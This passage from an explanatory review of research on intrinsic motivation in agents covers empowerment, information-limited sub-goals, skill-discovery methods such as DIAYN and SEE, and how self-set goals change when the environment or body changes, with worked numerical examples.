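where "past" means the states and actions so far. New information guides the present action but did not guide earlier ones. Old information guided earlier actions and no longer matters.

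Suppose an agent enters the right-hand room from the left. At the door it needs no new information, because it already knows that the goal is further east. One cell later, it needs 0.92 bits to choose a direction among the eight remaining cells. In a separate world with six rooms, van Dijk found that both new and old information were high around the doorways. New information, but not old, also peaked where straight lines from different doorways cross. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of sub-goal. At a doorway, the agent replaces one part of its goal with another, while at a crossing it adds detail to the information it already holds.

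A tight limit on goal information also produces what he calls ritualised behaviour. When several moves lead to equally short routes, the agent favours the ones it uses for other goals, because it can then act without checking which goal it has. In the world where naming the goal took 9.4 bits, this concentrated its trips along straight lines through the doorways, while an agent that chose equally among the shortest routes spread out much more. These habits don't lengthen any trip, but a still tighter limit would force the agent to accept worse routes.

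This behaviour resembles keeping options open. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an agent that takes the same action for many goals delays committing to one, so it may not have wasted any moves if its goal changes. It also reveals little about its goal to anyone watching. They compare this with empowerment, which encourages similar behaviour in an agent that has no goal.

Van Dijk also limited how finely the agent could describe its goal. He sorted the goals into a fixed number of groups, chosen to keep the most information about which action to take. In regular worlds with four, six and nine rooms, the agent used its limited capacity most fully when the number of groups equalled the number of rooms. In an irregular six-room world, seven groups did best, because splitting a large room made the groups more equal in size. So the groups depend partly on the walls and partly on the number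 of goals in each area. The number of goals matters because all goals are assumed to be equally likely.

Van Dijk and colleagues criticise earlier methods for building in a designer's idea of a good sub-goal, such as a doorway. Their definition does not build in such an idea, yet doorways still count as sub-goals under it. But it assumes that the agent already has a goal, and they leave aside how the agent acquires one.

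### Distances that include thinking

Adding up the information used over a whole trip changes which places count as close together. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022) define the distance from a state to a goal as

F = (information used)/β + (expected number of moves).

The information is the total amount by which the agent's choices on the way to that goal differ from its average behaviour. As in Ortega and Braun's rule, a lower β penalizes information more heavily.

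On an open 5-by-5 grid, the centre and a corner are four moves apart. With β at 100, going from the corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits, while going from the centre to the corner takes only 1.42, because the walls stop an agent that overshoots a corner but not one that overshoots the centre. On a larger grid, lowering β brought the corners closer together, although they are the furthest apart in moves. Archer and colleagues note that this depends on a collision with a wall wasting only one step. If collisions carried a further penalty, the corners would move apart.

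This makes it harder to choose sub-goals from a map. A shortest route also reaches each state along it by a shortest route, so the agent can make any of those states a sub-goal without adding moves. When the agent must also limit the information it uses, the best way to pass through a state may differ from the best way to stop there. For example, an agent walking to a far corner can cross the centre while paying little attention to its position, but stopping exactly at the centre takes attention. An agent that can use very little information might therefore do better to stop in corners, even though few shortest routes pass through them.

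### What a key is worth

A sub-goal can also be an object. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) describe a honey badger that has to take honey and flowers to a friend, drink often enough to survive, and get a key to open a door in the mountains. Their reward-free planner maximises the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint (for example, by dying of thirst), and joins these predictions into longer plans.

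When the friend is the final goal, the planner has a reason to fetch the key. An agent with no task needs another reason, and Ringstrom and Schrater propose using empowerment to justify goals. On this view, the key is valuable because it gives the agent more control.

The two rooms show how this might work. Suppose the door is locked, and the agent at S can move or stand still for eight steps. It can reach nine cells if the door stays locked and all 19 if it can open the door, so the key is worth log₂(19/9), or 1.08 bits. This approach has an advantage over methods based on a set of tasks because it doesn't require a list of trips the agent might make.

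Whether the key raises empowerment still depends on the horizon. An agent in an outer corner is four moves from the door, so with a three-step horizon the key adds nothing. With a very long horizon, picking up the key can lower empowerment. Suppose the key is in the left room, the agent can sense whether it has the key, and it can't put the key down. Before picking up the key, the agent could end in any of the nine left-hand cells without it or any of the 19 cells with it, which makes 28 outcomes. Afterwards, only the 19 outcomes with the key remain. Its empowerment would fall from 4.81 bits to 4.25, so it would leave the key on the floor. Anthony's agent left its box alone for much the same reason.

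### Is every goal equally likely when there is no task?

Most of these methods represent having no task by treating all possible goals as equally likely. This favours no particular goal, but the results depend on how the designer divides up the world. Suppose the designer splits each of the nine cells in the right-hand room into four. There are now 990 pairs of cells, and the share that lie in different rooms falls from 53% to 33%. The door therefore loses more than a third of its betweenness, even though the building has not changed.

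The choice also leaves out many goals that aren't a cell to reach. For example, an agent might want to avoid a place or keep moving between two places. Van Dijk notes that his mathematics would work for such goals, but his examples use destinations. Starting points are a problem too, because an agent starts each new trip from wherever the last one ended.

The effect of a wrong guess about the tasks depends on the method used to choose sub-goals. Suppose 81% of trips stay in the left room, 18% go between rooms and 1% stay in the right room. The door's betweenness falls to 18%, while the centre of the left room has 31%. By planning cost, however, the door remains the better sub-goal, with an average of 78 sequences per trip compared with 309 for the centre. Without the door as a sub-goal, trips between rooms require such long searches that the door is the better choice even when those trips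 are occasional. In a world with such a clear bottleneck, the designer's guess about the tasks can be badly wrong without changing the best sub-goal. On an open floor with no walls, a wrong guess would be more likely to change it.

An agent whose possible goals are equally likely still has a goal on every trip, so it should be grouped with agents that will receive a task later. If no task ever comes, the plan that takes the least effort is to stay put, and no sub-goal can improve on that. An agent can use the layout of its environment to decide where to break up a journey, but the layout gives it no reason to start one.

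An intrinsic measure could determine the agent's destinations, so that the set of tasks would come from its own behaviour. An agent that maximises the variety of its paths visits both rooms, so it is reasonable to describe it as having a broad spread of goals, and the door is a useful stop. An agent that maximises three-step empowerment heads only for the door, so treating all goals as equally likely would give it sub-goals for trips it will never make.

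## Learning agents that set their own goals

Most of the agents discussed so far started with a model or map of their world. Anthony's agent knew where every sequence of moves would lead, and the methods that find bottlenecks start from a complete graph. An agent in an unfamiliar place has neither, so it has to find out what it can do by trying. It also needs a way to score its attempts before it knows what is possible.

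### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

One solution is to let the agent invent skills and score them by how different they are from one another. The agent starts with a set of labels, such as the numbers 1 to 4, that mean nothing at first. At the start of each attempt, it draws a label at random and acts using a policy that takes the label as an extra input. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then estimates the probability of each label from the state the agent reached. The agent's reward rises with the probability of the label it drew.

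Suppose that in the two rooms, the agent happens to go north-west slightly more often with label 1 than with the other labels. The classifier learns this, so the agent gets more reward for going north-west when it draws label 1, and it does so more reliably. Small chance differences between labels grow into separate skills in this way, without anyone choosing where each skill leads.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, derived this reward from mutual information. If Z is the skill and S is the state where it ends, then

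I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)].

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z, and p(z|s) is the probability that the agent was using z, given that it ended in s. The agent doesn't know p(z|s), so it uses the classifier's estimate q(z|s) instead. The error from this substitution is

E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)],

which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the estimates. A divergence is never negative, so

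I(Z;S) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The quantity in the last pair of brackets is the agent's reward. With four equally likely skills and logarithms in base 2, the reward is 2 bits if the classifier gives the right label a probability of 100%, zero if it gives 25%, which is chance, and −2.3 bits if it gives 5%.

Suppose an agent has two skills. One ends in the left room 90% of the time, and the other ends in the right room 90% of the time. The mutual information between skill and room is then 0.53 bits. If the classifier gives the likelier skill a probability of only 70%, the average reward is 0.36 bits. On fresh experience, a poor classifier can only underestimate the agent's control, and training the classifier closes the gap.

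This reward can discourage exploration. Gregor and colleagues point out that when the agent reaches a new place, the classifier has not been trained on it and is likely to give the wrong label a high probability. An agent that has practised only in the left room may therefore get a low reward the first time it goes through the door, and learn to stay away. They also found the method hard to train with neural networks, so they developed a second version that treats the agent's ordinary actions as the choices to be inferred.

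### From a handful of skills to many

In the first version, the agent could also learn how often to use each skill. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, found that the agent then used the more distinctive skills more often, which gave them more practice, until it used only a handful. Their method, DIAYN, picks every skill equally often and rewards the agent for every state along the way instead of only the last one.

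DIAYN maximises

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term makes skills recognisable from the states they visit. The other two together equal H(A|S,Z), the randomness of the agent's actions within each skill. To be recognisable despite random moves, a skill must stay well away from the states that other skills visit. Noise had a similar effect on Anthony's agent, which spread its plans among four rooms only when its moves sometimes went wrong.

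In simulation, a two-legged runner called half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum upright and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some of the skills solved the problem without any reward for doing so.

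However, the researchers identified those skills afterwards by checking them against the reward. The agent had no reason to prefer running forwards to falling over. Eysenbach and colleagues also took the best skill on each of three locomotion tasks and trained it further with the task's reward, which was faster than starting from scratch. They didn't count the steps spent learning skills, so the gain applies when those steps don't matter or when many later tasks share them.

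### What the skills guarantee for later tasks

In the geometric picture described earlier, each policy is a point in a shape, positioned by how often it visits each state. The skills with the highest mutual information are at the corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is also at a corner.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that each of these skills is optimal for some reward. But in general, some rewards have no optimal skill among them, however many the agent learns, because beyond a certain number new skills are copies of old ones.

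Suppose an agent can pull one of four levers, and each sends it to one of three rooms, where it stays:

| Lever | Room A | Room B | Room C | Divergence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.02 bits |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.02 bits |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.02 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.58 bits |

Mutual information is the average divergence of the agent's skills from their overall average. It is highest when the agent uses levers 1, 2 and 3 equally often and never uses lever 4, because lever 4 is closer to the average. If room C later turns out to contain a trap, only lever 4 always avoids it, but the agent has no skill for pulling it.

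Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the average behaviour of the skills is always the best starting point against the worst possible reward. They score a starting point by adding the reward the agent still misses after adapting to the divergence between its old and new behaviour. In this example, the three skills together spread the agent evenly over the rooms, and no lever is more than 1.02 bits away from that even split. Any other starting point would be further from at least one lever.

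The proof assumes that the agent can make this change exactly and in one step. It leaves out how the agent would collect the data or update its policy, which is most of the work in practice. It also covers only an agent that will receive a task later. Without a task, the agent has no reason to use one of its skills rather than another.

### Skills that react along the way

Skills also change how much control an agent has. Ordinary empowerment uses sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, which is called open-loop control. A skill can respond to what happens, so it gives a closed-loop measure:

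E(s) = max I(Z; future state | s), over all sets of skills.

Suppose a lamp is off, and pressing its button flips it only half the time. An agent that must choose all its presses in advance has 0.32 bits of empowerment over the lamp, however many steps it has, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off after one press and more presses don't change that. An agent that can see the lamp can press until it lights and then stop, which gives it 0.90 bits in five steps and 0.99 in ten.

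Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which open-loop and closed-loop empowerment make different places attractive. A narrow corridor led to an open square marked like a chessboard. Only left and right moves were safe on one colour, and only up and down moves were safe on the other. Any other move sent the agent to a trap that was hard to escape. Safe moves sometimes failed, so an agent that didn't observe its position soon lost track of which colour it was on. When empowerment was measured open-loop, using action sequences fixed in advance, it was highest in the corridor and fell in the square as the sequences got longer. An agent that reacted to its position learned to move around the square safely.

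They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. They converted each agent's estimated empowerment into an approximate number of places it could reach reliably:

| World | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 by 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
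| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These results come from the second version of their method. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) reports that this version's reward is biased, which stops the agent from reaching the highest possible empowerment. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but the gap in the largest world is almost tenfold, and the lamp shows why we should expect a gap.

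### What an agent could control and what it controls now

An agent that is still learning can't yet do everything that is possible in its world. Its potential empowerment is the control it would have with the best set of skills. Its effective empowerment is the control it has with the skills it has learned so far, so effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment.

Suppose an agent in the two rooms can stand still and looks three steps ahead, but has skills only for reaching the door and the cells of the left room:

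| Position | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the left room | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |
| Door | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 8 cells, 3.00 bits |

An agent that has learned to use only the left of two connected rooms will stay in the centre of that room if it goes where it has the most control now. The door between the rooms would give it more control, but only once it has learned to use the right-hand room. Gregor and colleagues argue that the agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning. This is the right standard, but the agent has to estimate its future control before it has the experience to do so.

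### Empowerment in larger worlds

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used skill learning to maximise empowerment in much larger worlds than in earlier work. Their algorithm, SEE, trains one policy to look for states with high empowerment and another to carry out skills.

In each episode, the first policy acts for 100 steps. The agent then follows a random skill for the remaining 300 steps, or 900 in the most complex world. A classifier learns to identify the skill by comparing the state where the skill began with a later one. SEE estimates a state's empowerment by averaging the expected classifier reward of eight random skills starting there. That estimate is the reward for the first policy. The agent practises skills wherever the first policy takes it, so its skills improve in the places it tends to go.

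SEE's estimate is a lower bound on effective empowerment, which is a lower bound on potential empowerment, so the agent is still guided mostly by what it can do now. To encourage exploration, Ji and colleagues leave out part of the reward at the start of training and add it gradually later. Without that part, the reward no longer measures empowerment, but the agent is more likely to try new states.

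They tested SEE in four settings, and chose which variables counted as outcomes in each:

| World | Outcomes that counted | What the first policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in an arena | All 42 features of the ant and a ball | Go to the centre |
| The same arena | The ball's position | Go to the ball |
| Gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | Stay close behind the cubes |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 entries in the inventory | Gather materials and make tools |

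The skills then used these positions. For example, the ant kicked the ball in different directions, and the gripper knocked the cubes around. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then using it.

In the first three settings, the researchers compared SEE with two earlier methods of estimating open-loop empowerment, VIM and LatentGCE. VIM was unstable and barely moved the ant. LatentGCE also left the ant nearly still when all 42 features counted. When only the ball counted, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant would have less control over it. The code for these methods was not fully public, so the researchers wrote their own versions. Their LatentGCE gave the expected results on two simple test problems, but poor tuning may still explain some of the gap in the larger worlds.

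Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter, the game that Lidayan and colleagues gave to children and adults. SEE unlocked 7 or 8 of its 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic exploration. The agent made tools, killed or dodged enemies, and early in training built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting.

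This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can pursue empowerment in a rich world without a model. But some of the behaviour follows from the researchers' choice of variables. They counted only the inventory because the agent might learn to lower its own health if health counted too. The agent can then get a high score only by collecting and using things. Similarly, the ant went to the centre or to the ball depending on which features counted.

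The link between empowerment and achievements is also weak. When Ji and colleagues left out the part of the reward that makes it a measure of empowerment throughout training, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements. It unlocked far fewer when they included that part from the start. Exploration may therefore contribute as much to the achievements as control does.

In Craftax-Classic, the classifier learned from extra attempts in which the simulator copied a state and ran new skills from it. These attempts added about 0.9 steps for every step in the official count. Anthony's objection to methods that keep resetting the world therefore applies to this version of SEE. The versions for the ant and the gripper don't need copied states.

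A high empowerment estimate can also be misleading. In a continuous world, an agent could encode its skill in tiny changes of posture and appear to have enormous control. For such worlds, Ji and colleagues added noise to the classifier's input states so that only larger changes counted. They also restricted the form of the classifier. A more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates for the ant, but the ant explored less and ended up further from the centre.

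### Control over what an agent knows

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that measures such as novelty and empowerment tie an agent too closely to one environment. An agent that builds a perfect wooden fortress in a forest has little use for it in a desert. They propose measuring control over the agent's own store of knowledge instead:

max I(Z′;ω|Z), over all ways of choosing ω.

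Here Z is the agent's current library of knowledge, ω is a series of changes to it (such as combining two programs), and Z′ is the resulting library. If an agent can reliably turn its library into eight different versions, it has 3 bits of this kind of empowerment. The measure is higher when the agent can adapt its knowledge in many predictable ways.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent learns to play melodies. It notices that its programs for moving up and down in pitch are two cases of one program, and it combines a program for broken chords with one for repetition. Zhou and colleagues also keep only new programs that have already helped with a task, because a library of programs can be easy to change without being useful. Their proposal therefore suits an agent that receives a series of tasks better than one that has none. A designer would also have to choose how the agent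 can change its library, just as Ji and colleagues had to choose the variables.

### Choosing what to practise

SEE draws its skills at random, so it practises hopeless skills as often as promising ones. Other agents choose their goals, using a policy that takes a goal as an extra input so that a single network can learn to reach many goals.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes hindsight experience replay, a way to learn from failure in this setting. Suppose an agent in the two rooms tries to reach G but ends up at the door. It can store the trip both as a failure to reach G and as a successful trip to the door. The agent can therefore learn about many goals from one attempt, as long as it can work out what the reward would have been for each.

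The order of practice matters too. As Aubret and colleagues point out, a robot should learn to grasp an object before it learns to put the object in a box. One way for an agent to find a good order is to practise whichever goal it is improving at fastest. Suppose an agent now reaches the next cell every time, has gone from 20% to 50% success at reaching the door, and never reaches G. It is improving only at reaching the door, so it practises that. Once it can get through the door, it may start to reach G occasionally, and G then becomes the goal it is improving at.

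### One cycle of practice

In *Control What You Can*, Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019) built an agent that combines this rule with sub-goals. They tested it mainly in a simulated arena with a tool, a heavy object that the agent could move only with the tool, an object it could move in only half of the attempts, and an object that moved at random and that it could not control. The agent knew none of this at first. The designers told it only which numbers in its observations belonged together, such as the tool's two coordinates.

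A cycle begins when the agent chooses what to control. It scores each object, and its own position, by

|change in success rate per attempt| + a small bonus for surprise,

and usually picks one with a high score. The absolute value means that it also returns to skills that are getting worse. The surprise bonus helps before there is any progress to measure. When the agent bumps into the tool by accident, the tool moves, the agent's prediction fails, and the tool becomes worth investigating. The environment then picks a random target position.

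Suppose the agent has chosen the heavy object. It plans backwards by asking which task to do just before. For each candidate, it keeps a running average of

1 − (time taken)/(time allowed) + a bonus for surprise.

If the agent is allowed 1,600 steps to move the heavy object and needs 400 after fetching the tool, then fetching the tool scores 0.75, ignoring surprise. If the only other candidate that ever works takes 1,520 steps, it scores 0.05. Apart from occasional random choices, the agent picks candidates in proportion to their scores, so it fetches the tool first 94% of the time. It then applies the same method to fetching the tool and learns that it has to move itself first.

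To decide where to go, the agent uses a small network that learns which positions tend to come just before success or surprise. After about ten examples, the network can learn that the agent and the tool have to be in the same place, and it then proposes the tool's position as the sub-goal. A separate policy for each task controls the movements and receives a higher reward the closer it gets to its target. After the attempt, the agent updates its success rates, predictions, plans and policies, and begins again.

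The agent learned to move itself first, then turned to the tool and the unreliable object. After about 3.5 million steps, it began to move the heavy object, and after 10 million, it could control everything controllable. Agents trained with four comparison methods, including two that rewarded curiosity, learned only to move themselves, as did a version of the original agent without the surprise bonus. A version that divided its practice equally among all the tasks learned the hard ones more slowly.

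A second test used a robot arm that needed a hook to reach a box. The agent learned all three tasks. A simpler method with hindsight experience replay also learned them, but more slowly. The objects were close together, so the arm often moved them by accident, and planning made less difference.

These are sub-goals in the full sense. The agent chooses to go to the tool because it has learned that doing so helps it move something else. Nobody told it the order of the steps, but the designers defined the objects it could try to control, and a random process decided where each object should go.

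Learning progress also had a weakness. The agent ignored the object that never responded, but once it had mastered what it could, it spent most of its time on the object that worked only half the time. It could not tell luck from improvement, so when a run of good or bad luck changed its success rate, the change looked like progress. For example, if the agent measured success over 20 attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success, the rate would typically vary by about 11 percentage points without any learning.

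Ji and colleagues' 2026 work removes the need for a list of separate tasks, because SEE's skills start without any meaning, but someone must still specify which parts of the world matter.

### Language models with nothing to do

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so they don't have to discover skills from scratch in an unfamiliar situation. In Szeider's experiment, described earlier, each model ended every cycle by writing a note that became part of its next input. It could also store memories and message a human operator, but it could not run code or act on the outside world.

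Each of the 18 runs produced a project, experiments on the model's own behaviour, or philosophy. One run of OpenAI's o3 shows how organised a project could be. The model began with ant colonies, then proposed a "negative pheromone" to steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote an algorithm, analysed a simple case mathematically, planned a test in a grid world and wrote the program. In the last cycle, it worked through the program by hand and found four bugs. Each step prepared for the next, so the model formed sub-goals. It never ran the program, so nobody knows whether the idea worked.

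In one run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, and concluded that it could predict the type of action it would take better than the exact action.

The prompt clearly influenced these choices. It mentioned continuous exploration, and o3 set itself the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The prompt also told each model that it existed in cycles and would write private notes to itself, which encourages reflection on its own nature. Some ideas came from the operator. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 became interested in how limits create meaning after the operator mentioned being mortal.

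But all the models received the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why they behaved differently. GPT-5 and o3 produced a project in every run, and Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in every run. If the 18 results were shuffled at random among the models, three or more models would have three matching runs less than 2% of the time. Most of the difference between the models probably comes from training. Szeider suggests that the OpenAI models have a strong bias towards completing tasks, which would lead them to invent a task when they have none.

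The consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, at 0.2 or lower for every model, so similar runs are not very surprising. Grok 4 still produced all three patterns at a temperature of zero. The boundaries between the patterns are also a matter of judgement. For example, Szeider counts Grok's simulation of emotions as a project but notes that it had philosophical undertones.

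The models' descriptions of themselves don't help much either. When Szeider asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how much experience each run showed, the same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. GPT-5 and o3 gave their own runs a 1, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. A model that writes about its curiosity may just be writing what its training makes likely.

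The earlier test of whether a goal is the agent's own, based on how much the designer had to know about the result, also applies here. Nobody chose negative pheromones for o3, and the model kept working on the idea over several cycles, so in that limited sense the project was its own. The general decision to start a research project is much harder to credit to the model, because it was rewarded in training for useful work and prompted to explore.

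If o3 still started research projects after Szeider removed every mention of exploration from the prompt, the prompt would be a less likely explanation for them. Comparing a model before and after its training to follow instructions would show how much that training contributed to the habit. Szeider recommends repeating the experiment with open-source models, some of which are available in both versions.

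## Whether self-generated goals survive a change in the environment

Changing one sentence of a prompt might alter what a language model does when left alone. The effects of a change are easier to trace in an agent with an explicit intrinsic measure, because anyone can recalculate the measure afterwards and see which outcome now scores highest.

### The objective can last while the goals change

Suppose an agent that can move or stand still is in the left of the two rooms, maximising three-step empowerment. It is walking towards the doorway, which scores 3.91 bits. Someone then bricks up the doorway, and the agent updates its map. It can now reach only nine cells. The centre of the room and the four cells next to it tie for the highest score, at 3.17 bits, so the agent settles in one of them. Its goal has changed under the same objective. If the doorway reopens and the agent finds out, it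 will head there again.

An agent can also keep a goal when its objective changes. If a designer changed the objective from three-step empowerment to visiting as many different cells as possible, the agent would still go to the door, but only to pass through it. Anyone who calls an agent's goals stable therefore has to say whether they mean the objective or the goals that follow from it.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* requires only the objective to be stable. It compares an agent whose body changes to a person who loses a leg or goes blind but whose motives remain and adapt. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that a lasting drive to maintain oneself helps an agent cope with unfamiliar conditions. They reason that an agent that has to preserve its options for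 a long time must learn causes and effects that hold in many settings, because responses that suit only one setting will eventually fail. They report no experiments. Even if they are right, their argument supports only a stable objective, since an agent might have to drop one goal after another to keep its options open.

### How a small change reverses a choice

In one of Anthony's experiments, an agent starts on top of a wall between two similar rooms. It can step off to the east or west but cannot climb back. It plans two moves, forecasts two more, and keeps one plan. Over 1,000 runs, it went east 51.8% of the time and west 48.2%.

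Anthony then rotated the directions in the east room in half of the runs. The agent's model allowed for this, but the agent could not tell in advance which runs were affected, and it went west every time.

The reason is clearest for a single move in the open part of the east room:

| Attempted move | Possible results, equally likely |
|---|---|
| North | North or south |
| South | South or east |
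| East | East or west |
| West | West or north |

If the agent attempts all four moves equally often, it ends up in each of the four neighbouring cells equally often, so the entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. Each attempted move has two equally likely results, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the move is known. The agent's control is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and no other mix of moves gives it more. In the west room, where moves are reliable, it has 2 bits of control.

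Anthony compared this agent with one that counted the moves available to it, a number that rotation does not reduce. The second agent still chose plans that led east in 25.5% of runs, down from 32.4%. Anthony describes its choices as not significantly changed, although chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large in samples of 1,000. The move-counting agent still responded far less than the agent that measured control.

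The switch to the west room does not require a large change. If the directions are rotated with probability q, one-step control in the east room is

E = 2 − h(q), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| Chance of rotation | Control in the east room | Control in the west room | Better room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | Tie |
| 1% | 1.92 bits | 2.00 bits | West |
| 10% | 1.53 bits | 2.00 bits | West |
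| 50% | 1.00 bit | 2.00 bits | West |
| 100% | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | Tie |

Empowerment varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so a tiny change in the world changes each score only slightly. But an agent that always takes the highest score can switch goals abruptly when two scores are nearly tied. By this one-step measure, a 1% chance of rotation lowers control in the east room by only 4%, yet the agent should stop going there. A rotation that is certain makes no difference, because an agent that knows about it can correct for it.

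A choice with a clear lead is safer, because a change in the environment can reverse it only if some score changes by at least half that lead. In the two rooms, the door leads the centre by 0.45 bits over three steps, so it stays ahead as long as neither score changes by more than 0.22 bits. An agent could also respond more gradually by using Ortega and Braun's rule for choosing with limited information. With β at 5 and one unit of utility per bit of control, it would go west 60% of the time when the chance of rotation was 1%, and 99% of the time when the chance was 50%.

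Anthony's agent was also avoiding a problem it could easily have solved. The directions stay the same throughout a run, and any move in the open part of the east room would reveal whether they were rotated. An agent that observed the result of its first move would have 2 bits of control over each later move. Anthony's calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes the agent chooses all its moves in advance.

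### Acting on an outdated model

The agent on the wall had a model with the correct probabilities. Anthony notes that an agent's behaviour can be only as good as its model, but does not investigate this further. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* also assumes an exact model, and states that "not much is known about the theory" of learning and incomplete models.

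An agent can discover some mistakes by acting on them. Suppose someone bricks up the doorway between the two rooms without the agent noticing. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the doorway is blocked, and an ordinary move fails 10% of the time. If it tries to go through and fails, that probability rises to about 34%. A second failure raises it to 84%, and the agent will soon give up the doorway as a goal.

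The opposite mistake, missing a new doorway, can last indefinitely, because empowerment gives an agent no reason to look for one. The agent is drawn to places it overrates and learns their real value, but it may never visit places it underrates. In a similar example from the same paper, an agent avoids a region that seems noisy only because the agent has not explored it enough. A goal can therefore appear stable because the agent never checks the alternatives.

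### A different body or a different sensor

In the paper's main test of different bodies, the researchers placed agents in a Minecraft-inspired block world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. One agent could climb a single block, one could not climb, and one could fly. All of them could pick up, place and destroy blocks. Each turn, they chose the action that led to the highest estimated 15-step empowerment, counting only the places they could reach.

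After 1,000 turns, the three agents' worlds typically looked very different. The climbing agent dug down and built staircases with the blocks. The flying agent cleared a shaft through the middle, since blocks only got in its way. The agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

At each turn, the researchers also estimated how much empowerment another type of agent would have had in the same position. The climbing agent and the flying agent each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. If the climbing agent learned to fly, its staircases would become obstacles, and removing them might become its new goal. But each agent kept the same body throughout its run, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to such a change.

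Losing a sensor can change a goal even when the world and the agent's movements stay the same. Suppose the agent in the two rooms still knows where it starts, but at the end of a plan can sense only whether it is in the left room, at the door or in the right room. Over three steps, the door now has a value of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the agent can produce all three readings from there. It can do the same from every cell within two moves of the door, so nine cells tie, and an agent at the centre of either room no longer has a reason to go to the door.

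Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, actuators, policy or model leave it with fewer possible futures. They point out that damage can also make an agent worse at predicting which futures remain. A damaged agent may therefore choose a new goal just when its estimates are least reliable. They also expect short-term and long-term empowerment to lead to different actions, so agents with the same damage but different horizons might respond differently. In Anthony's box puzzle, for example, a longer forecast alone changed the agent's choice.

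### Other agents

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the Gaussian method used on pendulums to agents that affect one another. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise. If its own actions affect the outcome in only one direction, its empowerment is

E = ½ log₂[1 + S/(N + I)],

where S is the strength of its own effect, N is ordinary noise and I is interference from the others. With S at 1 and N at 0.1, an agent on its own has 1.73 bits. If a neighbour adds 0.9 of interference, it has 0.5 bits, although its own abilities are the same.

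The agents take turns working out the best use of their power, given what the others currently do. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve its own result alone. Each agent then acts to raise its own empowerment.

In the first test, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the tips. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon held back the weaker agent's pendulum. When the agents had similar strength, both pendulums could reach the top. When the stronger agent acted to raise the weaker agent's empowerment instead of its own, the weaker agent's pendulum could reach the top even when that agent would otherwise have been too weak.

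An agent may still be pushing its pendulum towards the top even if the pendulum stays down, because a stronger neighbour may be overpowering it. The pendulum's position alone therefore does not show whether the agent has abandoned that goal. An observer could find out by recording the torque the agent applied, or by removing the tendon and watching what the agent did next.

These results also complicate an argument by Christov-Moore and colleagues, who expect that agents seeking empowerment over long periods will find it worthwhile to help one another. In the pendulum test, sharing the top generally gave each agent less empowerment than a dominant agent had. However, the agents looked only 1.3 seconds ahead and could not die, so the test doesn't show what would happen over a longer period.

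The second test used a Vicsek flock, a standard model where each member moves at a constant speed and turns to match its neighbours. Without further control, all the members ended up moving in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell because each had little influence over its own heading. The researchers then let each of 125 members control its turning to maximise its influence over its heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

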